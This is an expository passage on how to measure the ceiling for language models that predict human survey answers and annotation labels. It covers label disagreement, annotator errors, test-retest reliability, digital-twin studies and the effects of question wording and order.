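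Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's annotators gave graded answers instead of choosing among three labels. A scale can show how far apart people are when they disagree. If half of them rate a statement 60% likely and the other half 40%, a forced choice could make that small difference in confidence look like a large disagreement. But a scale adds a source of variation, because people may use the same number to mean different things. Nie and colleagues kept the three labels so that they could compare their results directly with the original ones.

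CIFAR-10H, which Joshua Peterson and colleagues released in 2019, is a well-known image dataset with many labels per item. It has about 50 labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Unlike the SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI, these images weren't selected because people disagreed about them, and most people recognise most of them. If people chose all ten categories equally often for an image, the labels from two samples of 50 people would be about 0.2 apart by chance. For a clear photograph of a horse, the distance would be close to zero. Because most of the images are clear, a model's average distance across the dataset shows little about how it handles the few ambiguous ones, unless researchers report those separately.

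Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of competitions, brings several datasets together. The first edition, in 2021, set up a common way to test systems on data whose labellers disagree. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes the second, which concentrated on subjective judgements of text, such as whether a comment is misogynistic or offensive. The organisers scored systems with both cross-entropy, the expected loss from the canteen example, and F1, which compares their answers with a single correct label. They wrote that how best to evaluate systems when people often disagree needed further thought.

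The third edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), replaced scoring against a single label with two tasks. Systems predict the distribution of labels for an item in the first task, and the label each annotator gave it in the second. ChaosNLI's distributions can't support the second task on their own, because they don't show who gave each label.

The two tasks are related because predictions for individual annotators can be combined into a distribution. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to predict individual annotators' labels from examples. Combining these predictions also gave competitive results on the distribution task.

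One of the scores used for distributions in 2025 is the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. Its largest possible value is 2. With few annotators, sampling noise puts the score of even a perfect prediction well above zero. If five people label an item that splits the population 50/50, their labels can't split evenly, and a prediction of 50/50 will be off by 0.375 on average.

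### Which labels are mistakes

Collecting more labels doesn't remove mistakes from a distribution. If 3% of people click the wrong answer, two crowds of 100 will each give about three wrong labels, and their distributions will look as similar as if everyone had been careful. The close match between ChaosNLI's two crowds shows that the disagreement is reproducible, but some of it may come from mistakes.

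Zhou and colleagues checked 100 MNLI items from ChaosNLI, each with 100 labels, and marked the labels that would be wrong under almost any interpretation. Only 4 items had more than ten such labels, and none had more than 16.

This check probably misses some errors, because a mistaken label is only obvious if no careful person would choose it. Someone who believes the parachute statement is correct may click "neither" by accident, and the label will look like an honest opinion. If accidental clicks are equally likely to land on either of the other two answers, about half of the mistakes on that item will go unnoticed. The annotators' 92% accuracy on easy items suggests mistakes aren't negligible, although a few of the other 8% of labels may reflect unusual but reasonable readings.

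In *VariErr NLI*, the annotators rather than the researchers decided which labels were mistakes. They explained their labels in the first round, and in the second they judged whether each explanation supported its label, even if they would have chosen a different label themselves. This can reveal mistakes that look like reasonable opinions, because annotators can withdraw their own labels. Agreement rose when they did so, and rose further when their peers' judgements also counted.

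The choice of judge can change the ceiling considerably. Suppose 60 people say that a statement follows from its context, 30 say "neither" and 10 say that it contradicts the context. The ten withdraw their labels when they read the item again. The 30 stand by theirs, but most of their peers reject them:

| Labels removed as errors | Remaining split | Highest possible agreement with individuals | Lowest possible expected loss (nats) |
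|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60/30/10 | 60% | 0.90 |
| Those their own annotators withdraw | 67/33/0 | 67% | 0.64 |
| Those that most peers reject as well | 100/0/0 | 100% | 0 |

The last row counts a minority's considered opinion as a mistake, so a model that ignored the minority would get a perfect score. But leaving in the ten accidental labels would reward a model for predicting accidents. A ceiling based on withdrawn labels avoids both problems in this example. However, people can defend a mistake out of pride, or drop a good answer when they see that nobody else chose it.

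Removing errors also changes what a model has to predict. The splits in the first two rows are a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.19 apart, more than the 0.173 that Wu and colleagues' model achieved on the MNLI items. This distance is sensitive to answers that appear in only one of the two distributions. Two mistaken labels out of 100 produce a distance of about 0.08 if both are for an answer nobody else chose.

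Label errors seem to have little effect on ChaosNLI scores. Zhou and colleagues corrected their 100 items by removing wrong answers that more than five people had given, then scored their methods again. Most results hardly changed, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The largest difference, about 0.01, was for the method that used the same labels to adjust its probabilities. A few bad labels made little difference because the models were still so far from people, but errors would matter more for a model with a distance near 0.05.

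Comparing models with people doesn't settle which labels are errors either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with one human annotator at a time. The models agreed with that person much less often on texts that had divided the other annotators, and they disagreed more with one another on those texts. The paper concludes that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from ambiguity in the text or the instructions rather than from errors particular to the models. That is plausible, but texts that are difficult without being ambiguous could produce the same pattern, because people and models would both make more mistakes on them.

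What counts as an error also depends on the instructions. Nie and colleagues told ChaosNLI annotators to choose "definitely correct" only when a statement definitely follows, but also to pick the best category if they were unsure. A strict judge could say that a parachute doesn't guarantee a safe landing and reject all 50 of the labels that called the statement correct. Nie and colleagues would keep those labels, because they want to measure how people ordinarily understand language rather than how well people apply a formal definition. The highest possible agreement on that item is 100% under the strict rule and 50% under theirs.

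## How often people repeat their own answers

Each ChaosNLI annotator labelled an item only once, so researchers can't tell from the dataset whether the 50/50 split on the parachute item comes from people with settled readings or from people who waver. They would have to ask the same people again to find out.

Test-retest agreement is the share of answers that people repeat when they are asked the same questions again. A model can exceed it, and people's memory of their first answers can push it higher than any model could reach. Studies that simulate individuals still often use it as the benchmark for a perfect score, on the grounds that nothing should predict people better than they predict themselves.

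### What a retest mixes together

Suppose Maya says she has "some" confidence in the press, and two weeks later says she has "hardly any". She may have clicked the wrong button, she may be unsure and pick whichever answer comes to mind, or a scandal in between may have changed her opinion. A single retest can't distinguish these explanations, because each would produce the same pair of answers.

They affect a model differently, though. Nothing in Maya's past would help a model predict a slip of the mouse. Her uncertainty also limits how well a model can predict her answers, although the model could learn which way she leans. A real change of mind lowers her agreement with herself, but it doesn't lower the model's best possible score if the model uses information from June to predict her June answer.

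Memory can raise the agreement between someone's first and second answers above the true ceiling on a model's accuracy. Someone who would choose "yes" 70% of the time if asked afresh, and "no" otherwise, would repeat their answer 58% of the time. If they remember their first answer half the time and give it again, their agreement rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58, or 79%. But a model predicting their first answer still can't expect to be right more than 70% of the time.

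### A two-week retest of 1,052 people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) retested 1,052 US adults. They have since rewritten the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Participants talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their lives and opinions. They then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

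The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 information about one participant at a time and asked it to answer as that person. This information ranged from only age, gender, race, party and ideology to the interview transcript and the person's survey answers, apart from the ones the model had to predict. The researchers dropped 27 GSS questions that closely resembled interview questions, which left 150.

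Participants repeated their first answer to a GSS question 79.5% of the time. The simulation based on demographics matched their first answers 60.4% of the time, and the one based on both the interview and survey matched 72.8%. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the questions it had to predict, and it reached 75.2%.

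How often participants repeated their answers depended heavily on the type of question. They repeated 88.4% of their answers to yes/no questions and 72.3% on ordered scales, where moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a different answer. For individual personality items, they repeated 57%.

Some of the inconsistency must be error. Answers to two questions about family origins correlated at only 0.85 over the two weeks, even though family origins can't change in that time. To judge how much memory and real change affected answers to other questions, Park and colleagues compared their results with reliability estimates that Hout and Hastings published in 2016, based on people who answered GSS questions three times at two-year intervals.

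Three rounds make it possible to separate error from change, because random error lowers the correlation between any two rounds equally, whereas real changes add up over time. If the reliability of a question is 0.73 and true opinions correlate at 0.95 from one round to the next, the observed correlations are:

neighbouring rounds: 0.73 × 0.95 = 0.694

first and last rounds: 0.73 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.659

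The reliability is 0.73, found by multiplying the two correlations between neighbouring rounds and dividing by the correlation between the first and last rounds (0.694 × 0.694 / 0.659).

By the same logic, a two-week correlation should be slightly below the reliability if any opinions changed. Instead, it was higher for 108 of the 131 questions the studies shared, with an average of 0.81 compared with 0.73. Park and colleagues infer that few opinions changed in two weeks and that some people remembered their answers, although filling in the survey online may also have made people more consistent. The people who came back may have been unusually careful too, since only 72% of those who finished the first round finished the second.

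### Measuring from the modal answer

Dividing the simulation's 72.8% accuracy by the 79.5% rate at which participants repeated their own answers gives 92%. That figure can overstate how much the simulation captured about these people, because a method that uses no knowledge of any individual also scores well. Giving every participant the sample's most common answer to each question is right 59.3% of the time, which becomes 75% after the same division.

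The baseline-adjusted score is a fairer measure. It has the same form as completeness, with the most common answer as the naive prediction and the retest in place of the best possible prediction. For the combined simulation, it is (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or 67%.

| Predictions | Accuracy | Divided by retest | Share of distance from modal answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
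| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The demographic simulation seems to be most of the way to a perfect score in one column but close to zero in the next. The interview clearly improves the score in both. With GPT-4o, the model that Park and colleagues used in 2024, the combined simulation matched 68.3% of answers, which is 86% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers in the retest. It covered 45% of the distance from the modal answer's score to the retest rate, so the newer model's improvement also looks larger on this scale.

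Modal answers from older public data predict participants' answers almost as well as modal answers from the sample itself. On the 132 questions where the comparison was possible, the most common answers in the 2022 GSS matched 56.3% of participants' answers, compared with 57.2% for the sample's own modal answers. Using the older data avoids a possible objection that the baseline is unfair because it requires data from the sample.

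Retest agreement also helps interpret differences between groups. The simulations were least accurate for people who had not finished high school and for households with incomes under $10,000, and these groups changed their own answers most. For the combined simulation, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 2.7 points, while the largest gap in people's consistency was 3.5 points. Some of the simulation's lower accuracy for these groups may therefore reflect their less consistent answers. The demographic simulation's gap of 6.9 points is harder to explain this way.

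Outside researchers can't fully repeat the study, because the interview transcripts are private. Three of its authors cofounded a company that develops simulations of people, although they collected the data first.

### Personality and economic games

The personality questionnaire measures five traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each participant, Park and colleagues correlated the five simulated scores with the five real ones. The average correlation was 0.73 for the demographic simulation and 0.86 for the combined one, compared with 0.95 between participants' own scores in the two rounds.

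The 0.73 is less impressive than it looks, because a simulation that gives everyone the typical profile will correlate well with most people if most rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. The demographic simulation was off by 0.65 points on average, the same as predicting the sample's mean for everyone. The combined simulation was off by 0.47, and participants' second answers differed from their first by 0.30, so the extra information closed about half the gap between the demographic simulation's error and the retest difference.

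A harder test is predicting which people score higher than others on a trait such as extraversion. Correlating scores across people within each trait gave 0.56 for the interview simulation, compared with 0.86 for the participants' retest.

Normalising each person's score separately can inflate the result, because a few people with low retest correlations can raise the average considerably. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes this method, which divides a simulation's accuracy for each participant by that participant's own consistency. If a simulation correlates at 0.8 with two people whose retest correlations are 1.0 and 0.5, the individual ratios are 0.8 and 1.6, which average 1.2, whereas dividing the average scores gives 1.07. This may be why Park and colleagues' normalised personality score for the combined simulation is 1.00, even though 0.86 is only about 91% of 0.95.

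In the economic games, participants decided how much money to give away, entrust to a partner or pay into a common pot, and whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, their second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average:

| Predictions | Average error in the games |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 0.29 |
| Sample mean | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographics | 0.27 |
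| Model fine-tuned on demographics alone | 0.25 |
| Participants two weeks later | 0.21 |

Richer information did not help here, and the combined simulation did no better than the sample mean. The fine-tuned model in the table did better than both by giving every participant the same answer in each game. One likely reason is that the median, rather than the mean, minimises average absolute error, so a mean baseline can make a model look better than it is. Within each game, the combined simulation's choices correlated with people's at only 0.11, compared with 0.44 for the retest, so its choices barely distinguished generous players from selfish ones.

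### Why a model can beat the retest

As with Richie and colleagues' simulated annotators, a retest compares one noisy answer with another, whereas a model can always give the likelier one.

Suppose each person answers a yes/no question twice, independently, and gives their likelier answer with probability *p* each time. They give the same answer both times with probability p² + (1 − p)². If this agreement is 80%, *p* is (1 + √0.6)/2, or about 0.89. Always predicting each person's likelier answer therefore matches about 89% of responses, nine points above the retest agreement.

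That figure is correct only if everyone is equally unsure. If 60% of people are certain of their answer and the other 40% toss a coin, people also repeat 80% of their answers, because half of the coin-tossers get the same result twice. But in this case the best possible model matches only 80% of answers. If people's tendencies are stable and they don't remember their earlier answers, the ceiling for a yes/no question that people answer the same way 80% of the time lies between 80% and the earlier figure.

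A similar range applies to questions with more than two answers. If someone's most likely answer has probability *p*, they give it twice with probability p², so their agreement rate is at least p². The rate can't exceed *p*, because no answer has a higher chance of coming up the second time. The ceiling, *p*, is therefore between the agreement rate and its square root.

For the 150 GSS questions, the ceiling is between 79.5% and 89%. The combined simulation scores 72.8%, which is 82% to 92% of the ceiling and covers 45% to 67% of the distance from the modal answer's score to the ceiling. If people's memory of their first answers inflated their agreement on the retest, the true ceiling could be below 79.5%, and the simulation would be closer to it than calculated here.

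The distinction matters most when a model matches people's answers almost as often as they repeat them. On the 18 GSS questions with unordered categories, the fine-tuned model matched 85.7% of answers, and participants repeated 86.0% of theirs. Treating the retest rate as the ceiling would leave almost no room for improvement, but taking its square root puts the ceiling at about 93%, so a better model might still gain several points.

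### Models that repeat themselves more than people do

Park and colleagues ran two of their simulations a second time for 200 participants. On the GSS, the interview simulation repeated 96% of its answers and the combined simulation 95%, compared with 80% for the participants. The gap was larger for individual personality items, where the interview simulation repeated 92% of its answers and participants repeated 58%. In the games, the figures were 89% and 53%.

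A simulation can repeat its answers consistently and still fail to match what people said. The combined simulation, for example, differed from its own earlier answers on about 5% of General Social Survey (GSS) questions and from the participants' answers on about 27%.

Consistency helps a model predict people's answers, as it did for the model that always predicts soup. But a researcher studying how much people's opinions fluctuate would learn little from a simulation whose answers hardly change.

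There is no simple correction of accuracy for unreliability on both sides, so Park and colleagues also report correlations, which they adjust with Spearman's correction for attenuation. They use a type of correlation that estimates how closely underlying attitudes match from the categories people choose. For GSS questions with ordered answers, the combined simulation's correlation with participants was 0.64. The participants' two rounds correlated at 0.76 and the simulation's two runs at about 0.98, so the corrected value is:

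0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98) = 0.74

Almost all of the correction comes from the participants. Treating the simulation as perfectly consistent would give 0.73.

The highest possible value for the corrected correlation of 0.74 is 1, because the correction has already removed the participants' inconsistency. Its closeness to the retest's 0.76 therefore doesn't show that the simulation predicts people's answers nearly as well as they do themselves. Before the correction, a perfectly consistent simulation could have reached √0.76, or 0.87. For yes/no questions, the correction raises the correlation from 0.76 to 0.82, which also leaves a gap that random inconsistency doesn't explain.

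### Digital twins and generous scores

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a dataset for building digital twins, or simulations of particular people. It contains answers from 2,058 people in the United States to more than 500 questions. On questions from 17 tasks that people answered twice, their test-retest accuracy was 81.7%. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that the original twins reached 71.7%, or about 88% of the test-retest figure.

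These percentages are not directly comparable with Park and colleagues' GSS results, because the scoring gives partial credit. For a yes/no question, an answer scores 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. For a numerical question, the score is:

accuracy = 1 − (difference between the answers / range of possible answers)

A twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. If people's answers are spread evenly over the scale, random guesses score 0.62 on average, and always answering 4 scores 0.71. A twin can therefore be over 70% accurate without any information about the person.

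Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how much the personal information adds. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies with 164 preregistered outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They then compared each person's answers with those of a twin that had all the earlier answers, and with several simpler alternatives:

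| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins were 0.119 more accurate than random answers. A model given no information about the person was 0.105 more accurate than random answers, which is 88% of the full twins' advantage. The difference between the full twins and the demographic ones was not statistically significant.

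The correlations show a clearer benefit from the extra answers. Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each outcome, so correctly predicting which option most people prefer does not raise them. But a correlation of 0.197 means the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. Inconsistent human answers are unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. If the retest correlation for these outcomes were as low as 0.5, correcting for it would raise the twins' correlation only to 0.28.

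Changing the language model doesn't seem to make digital twins much more accurate. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) built twins from the Twin-2K-500 data with several other models. Average accuracy over the 17 tasks ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, close to the original result. Most correlations for individual items were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were within the range expected from random answers.

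Twins can also reproduce an experiment's results while revealing little about individuals. Wang and colleagues point out that randomly shuffling simulated answers between people would leave the average and the distribution unchanged, but would remove any information about the person each answer was supposed to represent. They reconstructed 12 studies from the Twin-2K-500 data and found that the twins could match average effects but provided little information about who differed from the average.

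Park and colleagues found a much larger benefit from personal information, and they repeated one of Peng and colleagues' tests. Their demographic simulation matched a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time, but matched the person only 61% of the time. The combined simulation reversed this, matching the uninformed simulation 64% of the time and the person 73%.

The questions may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Many GSS questions concern religion, family and work, which the interviews also covered. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one GSS question in ten and a basis for inferring another four in ten. Peng and colleagues' studies often asked about unfamiliar scenarios. Richer information didn't improve predictions in the economic games either, which fits this explanation. But the models and scoring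 also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the questions.

### Removing inconsistency before scoring

Another approach is to score a model against people's stable opinions, meaning what they would say without random inconsistency. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates how consistent annotators are with themselves, uses this to separate their stable opinions from noise, and compares each of the model's predictions with each annotator's stable opinion.

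A simplified example shows how the separation works. Suppose 60% of annotators label a comment toxic and 40% label it harmless. If annotators repeat their labels 80% of the time, the earlier calculation implies that about 11% of labels differ from the annotator's usual opinion. Let *s* be the share whose stable opinion is "harmless". The observed 40% combines the members of this group who gave their usual answer with the members of the other group who slipped:

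0.40 = 0.89 s + 0.11 (1 − s)

This gives an *s* of about 37%. A classifier that calls the comment toxic agrees with 60% of the labels but 63% of the stable opinions. The remaining 37% is disagreement between people, so no single answer can match everyone's opinion. If only 11% of annotators had called the comment harmless, slips alone could explain the disagreement.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to existing datasets, including one of toxic online comments. They measured performance with ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The correction lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.73.

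The score falls when noise is removed from the labels because this method also counts disagreement between annotators. The usual method merges their labels into one correct answer per comment, which hides that disagreement. Scoring against individual annotators includes it, which lowers the score, while removing their slips raises it slightly. The disagreement had a far larger effect here than the slips. The figures describe classifiers from 2021 or earlier, so they are evidence about the scoring method and not about how well current models detect toxicity.

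The correction depends on an accurate estimate of people's consistency. If annotators remember their earlier labels, they will seem more consistent than they are, and the method will count some of their slips as stable opinions. If they change their minds between the two occasions, it will count some of their real opinions as slips. These errors can make the remaining disagreement between people look larger or smaller than it is.

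## How wording and presentation change the ceiling

A retest usually repeats the same questions in the same words and order, so it can't show how much the answers depend on wording or order. Researchers measure this by giving different people different versions of a question.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two plans for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first plan would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these 152 people, 72% chose the first plan, whose outcome is certain. Another 155 people read the same plans described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds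 chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first plan.

Later studies also find the effect, though it is often smaller. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect size of 1.05 for the original study, using Cohen's h. This measures the difference between two proportions, and values above 0.8 are conventionally considered large. The paper lists 0.97 for a 2001 experiment, but 0.31 and 0.52, on a similar scale, for reviews of framing research from 1998 and 2018.

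The order of questions matters too. In a 1980 survey, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters from other countries. 55% said yes when this question came first, and 75% did when it followed a question about whether Communist countries should let in American reporters. Presumably, people who had just claimed a right for their own side felt they should grant it to the other. In the original 1948 experiment, the shares were 37% and 73%. The effect was smaller in 1980 because more people said yes without the earlier question. Many Labs, a 2014 project that repeated well-known experiments with 36 groups of participants, found both the disease effect and the reporter effect again.

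### Predictions that use the wording

Suppose 80% of people say "yes" to a question under one wording and 30% under another, and half the sample sees each. Overall, 55% say "yes", so a model that isn't given the wording each person saw can match at most 55% of responses. A model that is given the wording can answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, which matches 80% and 70% of responses, or 75% overall. Differences in wording therefore add noise only if the researcher ignores which wording each person saw. For the disease problem, the ceiling is 53% without the wording and 75% with it.

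For the question about reporters, knowing the order doesn't raise the highest possible accuracy. Most people say "yes" in either order, so always answering "yes" is the best strategy, and it matches 65% of responses if half the sample gets each version. The 20-point shift between orders affects the score only when the model is scored on its probabilities. The lowest possible expected log loss is then 0.647 nats for a model that ignores the order and 0.625 for one that uses it.

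Pooling the two wordings can also make a poor prediction of the label distribution look perfect. In the 80/30 example, a model that predicts 55% "yes" has a Jensen-Shannon distance of zero from the pooled answers, but about 0.19 from the answers to the first wording and 0.18 from the answers to the second.

It is just as important to give the model the same wording that people saw. If a researcher shortens a question to fit a prompt, and this happens to turn the first wording into the second, a model that perfectly predicts the most common answer to the version it was given will answer "no" and match only 20% of the people it is scored against.

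### Which variation counts as noise

Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s and 1970s. It divides the variance in a set of answers among people, items, occasions and wordings, and among combinations of these, such as one person's reaction to one wording. The researcher then decides what to measure and which conditions could just as well have been different. Only variation from those conditions counts as noise, so the reliability of the same answers can differ depending on these choices.

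Suppose a researcher uses a survey question to rank people by how much they favour immigration. Suppose also that half of the variance between people's answers comes from their underlying attitudes, 20% from individual reactions to the wording and 30% from slips and passing moods. The reactions to wording persist, so someone who bristles at the word "quota" today will bristle again next month. The reliability is 0.70 if the researcher only wants to predict answers to this exact question, because those reactions then count as signal. It falls to 0.50 if the question is one of many that could have measured the same attitude, because the reactions then count as noise.

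Let *A* be the variance from attitudes, *W* the variance from individual reactions to wordings and *E* the rest. If everyone answers the same *n* wordings *k* times each, and *E* is independent each time, the average answer has these reliabilities:

for these exact wordings: (A + W/n) / (A + W/n + E/(nk))

for the attitude: A / (A + W/n + E/(nk))

Square roots of these give the highest correlations for a model that predicts both the attitude and the reactions to the wording, and for one that predicts only the attitude:

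| What each person answers | Ceiling for these exact wordings | Ceiling for the attitude |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, once | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| One wording, four times | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Four wordings, once each | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Asking a question four times in the same words removes much of the noise from slips and moods but none from the wording. Asking it once in each of four different wordings reduces both.

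A ceiling from one fixed questionnaire is therefore too high for claims about the underlying attitude. In the first row, a model that predicted everyone's attitude perfectly would score 0.71 and seem to fall short of the 0.84 ceiling. A model that reached 0.84 would also be predicting people's reactions to the wording, and its predictions would correlate with their attitudes at only about 0.85. The retest figures for digital twins and interview-based simulations have the same limitation, because the second round repeated the first round's questions.

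A shift that affects everybody equally doesn't appear in these formulas, because it doesn't change who scores higher than whom. But it adds noise if different people see different wordings, just as a harsh rater does when different people rate different items.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* draws on a survey of Baltimore residents. Ranking 22 questions by average answer gave almost the same order in two random halves of the respondents, with a correlation of 0.98. GPT-4.1 reached 0.71, so noise from the choice of respondents explains very little of its shortfall. But both halves answered the same questionnaire, so their agreement doesn't show that the ranking would stay the same if the questions were reworded.

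### Comparing people's shifts with a model's

A researcher can also score a model on the shift itself, by giving both wordings to people and to the model and comparing how far their answers move. This needs much more human data than scoring the answers does. If 100 people see each wording and about half choose a given answer, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so an experiment will often miss a real shift of five points. A model can answer thousands of times, which makes the same shift easy to detect. Counting statistically significant shifts can therefore make models look more sensitive than people even when both shift equally.

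The noise ceiling for shifts is also lower than the one for answers. Suppose the average answers to a set of questions have a reliability of 0.8 under each of two wordings, and the noise-free averages correlate at 0.9 between wordings. A perfect model could correlate with the measured averages at 0.89. Subtracting one set of averages from the other removes most of the signal, because the two sets share it, but adds their noise together. The shifts therefore have a reliability of only 0.29, and a model that predicted every shift perfectly would correlate with the measured shifts at 0.53. The Baltimore survey shows a similar drop for differences between groups. The two halves of the sample agreed at 0.98 on average answers, but at only 0.55 on which questions separated full-time workers from unemployed people. The smaller size of these groups must also have contributed to the drop.

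Early tests found little similarity between how people's and language models' answers shift with wording. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes one comparison in which models lacked biases familiar from human surveys, such as a tendency to agree with statements, and changed their answers after rewordings that did not affect people's.

Liu and colleagues ran a broader test in which ten models simulated the participants in 12 published experiments, including the disease problem. People's choices reversed between the two wordings, but the models often chose the certain outcome under both. A model that always chose the certain outcome would match about 47% of the original participants, fewer than one that always chose the gamble. Across all the tests in which people had shown an effect, half of the simulations showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the simulated effects that went in the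 right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the published size.

Telling a model to act as a participant did not reliably help, and adding a detailed life story to basic demographics made no difference on average. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, so larger models may do better.

The comparison of sizes also depends on which human study sets the standard. The 1998 review of framing research found an effect of 0.31, less than a third of the 1.05 in the original disease experiment. A model that matched the review exactly would get the size badly wrong when judged against the original experiment, although the review covers many tasks besides the disease problem. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) converted each human observation in one survey experiment into a prompt instead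 of relying on a published summary. The models it tested also got several directions right but did not consistently match the sizes.

Other shifts go in the same direction as people's but are too strong. People tend to judge a harmful action as worse than an equally harmful failure to act, and Cheung and colleagues found in 2025 that language models show this tendency more strongly than people do. *OMIT the Action* (2026) objects that this result comes from only 13 pairs of scenarios and a few model families.

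Raw agreement rewards this kind of exaggeration, just as it rewards always predicting soup in the canteen example. To reach the 75% ceiling in the 80/30 example, a model has to shift by 100 percentage points between the wordings, twice as far as people do. A model that reproduced the human rates of 80% and 30% would match only 63% of responses. Researchers who want realistic shifts need to compare the model's distribution of responses with people's under each wording.

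A yes/no question can also shift a model in the opposite direction from people. People are somewhat more likely to agree when a question asks for a "yes" or "no", which is called acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that changing questions to this format significantly affected models' answers in several tasks and languages, but the models leaned towards "no".

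A model may lean this way because it favours one verdict on the issue, the word "no" itself, or whichever option comes last. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates these explanations in 1.35 million trials with ten models and 20 moral dilemmas. Asking whether an act is wrong instead of whether it is acceptable reverses the verdict that "no" expresses, while printing "no" before "yes" changes only its position.

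### Changes that people ignore and models notice

Reversing the order of the answer options shouldn't change what a question means, and in human surveys it usually has only a modest effect. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved the average answers of a 3.5-billion-parameter language model by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly one point on a five-point scale. The paper suggests that the model's small size may be one reason.

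Larger models still have this problem to some degree. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) ran over 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models, using World Values Survey questions and ten kinds of changes to the prompts. All the models favoured the last answer on the list. People sometimes do this too, so the direction of the bias alone can't show whether a model has learned a human habit or is reacting to the prompt's layout. Models may also prefer an option because of its label, such as the letter A. According to *Probable but Not Valid*, correcting for order and labels moves models' survey answers closer to an even split across the options, which suggests that some of their apparent opinions come from the format.

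Few studies have tested the same wording changes on people and models. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave both the same text classification tasks with modified instructions. Both changed their answers when the researchers used different labels or a different label format, but typing errors and reversed label order affected people less than models. Changing the labels or their format may alter how someone understands the task, whereas a careful reader can still understand instructions that contain a typo.

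Changes in presentation sometimes affect people more than models. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians' decisions changed about 20% more than models' did when an AI system turned written cases into conversations or summaries. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), replacing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem made both people and models more or less accurate. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues found that people given irrelevant instructions ignored the instructions and did the underlying task well. Researchers had assumed that people would do badly, so they had taken the same behaviour in models as a sign that the models were not humanlike.

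A model can also miss a change that people notice. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reworded 30 moral scenarios so that a small change in the text made a large change in meaning. People and models rated each scenario from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very good):

| Change to the scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
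|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him becomes to "shave" him | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly "neighbor" becomes on an elderly "mosquito" | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself becomes before buying food for one's children | 2.56 to −0.32 | 3.70 to 3.81 |

Over all 30 scenarios, people's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, while the four models' ratings moved by 0.42 to 1.25. One of the four was Centaur, which was trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well notice the mosquito. But the result shows why stability is a poor goal in itself, since a model that never changed its answer would pass every test that only adds typos and fail this one.

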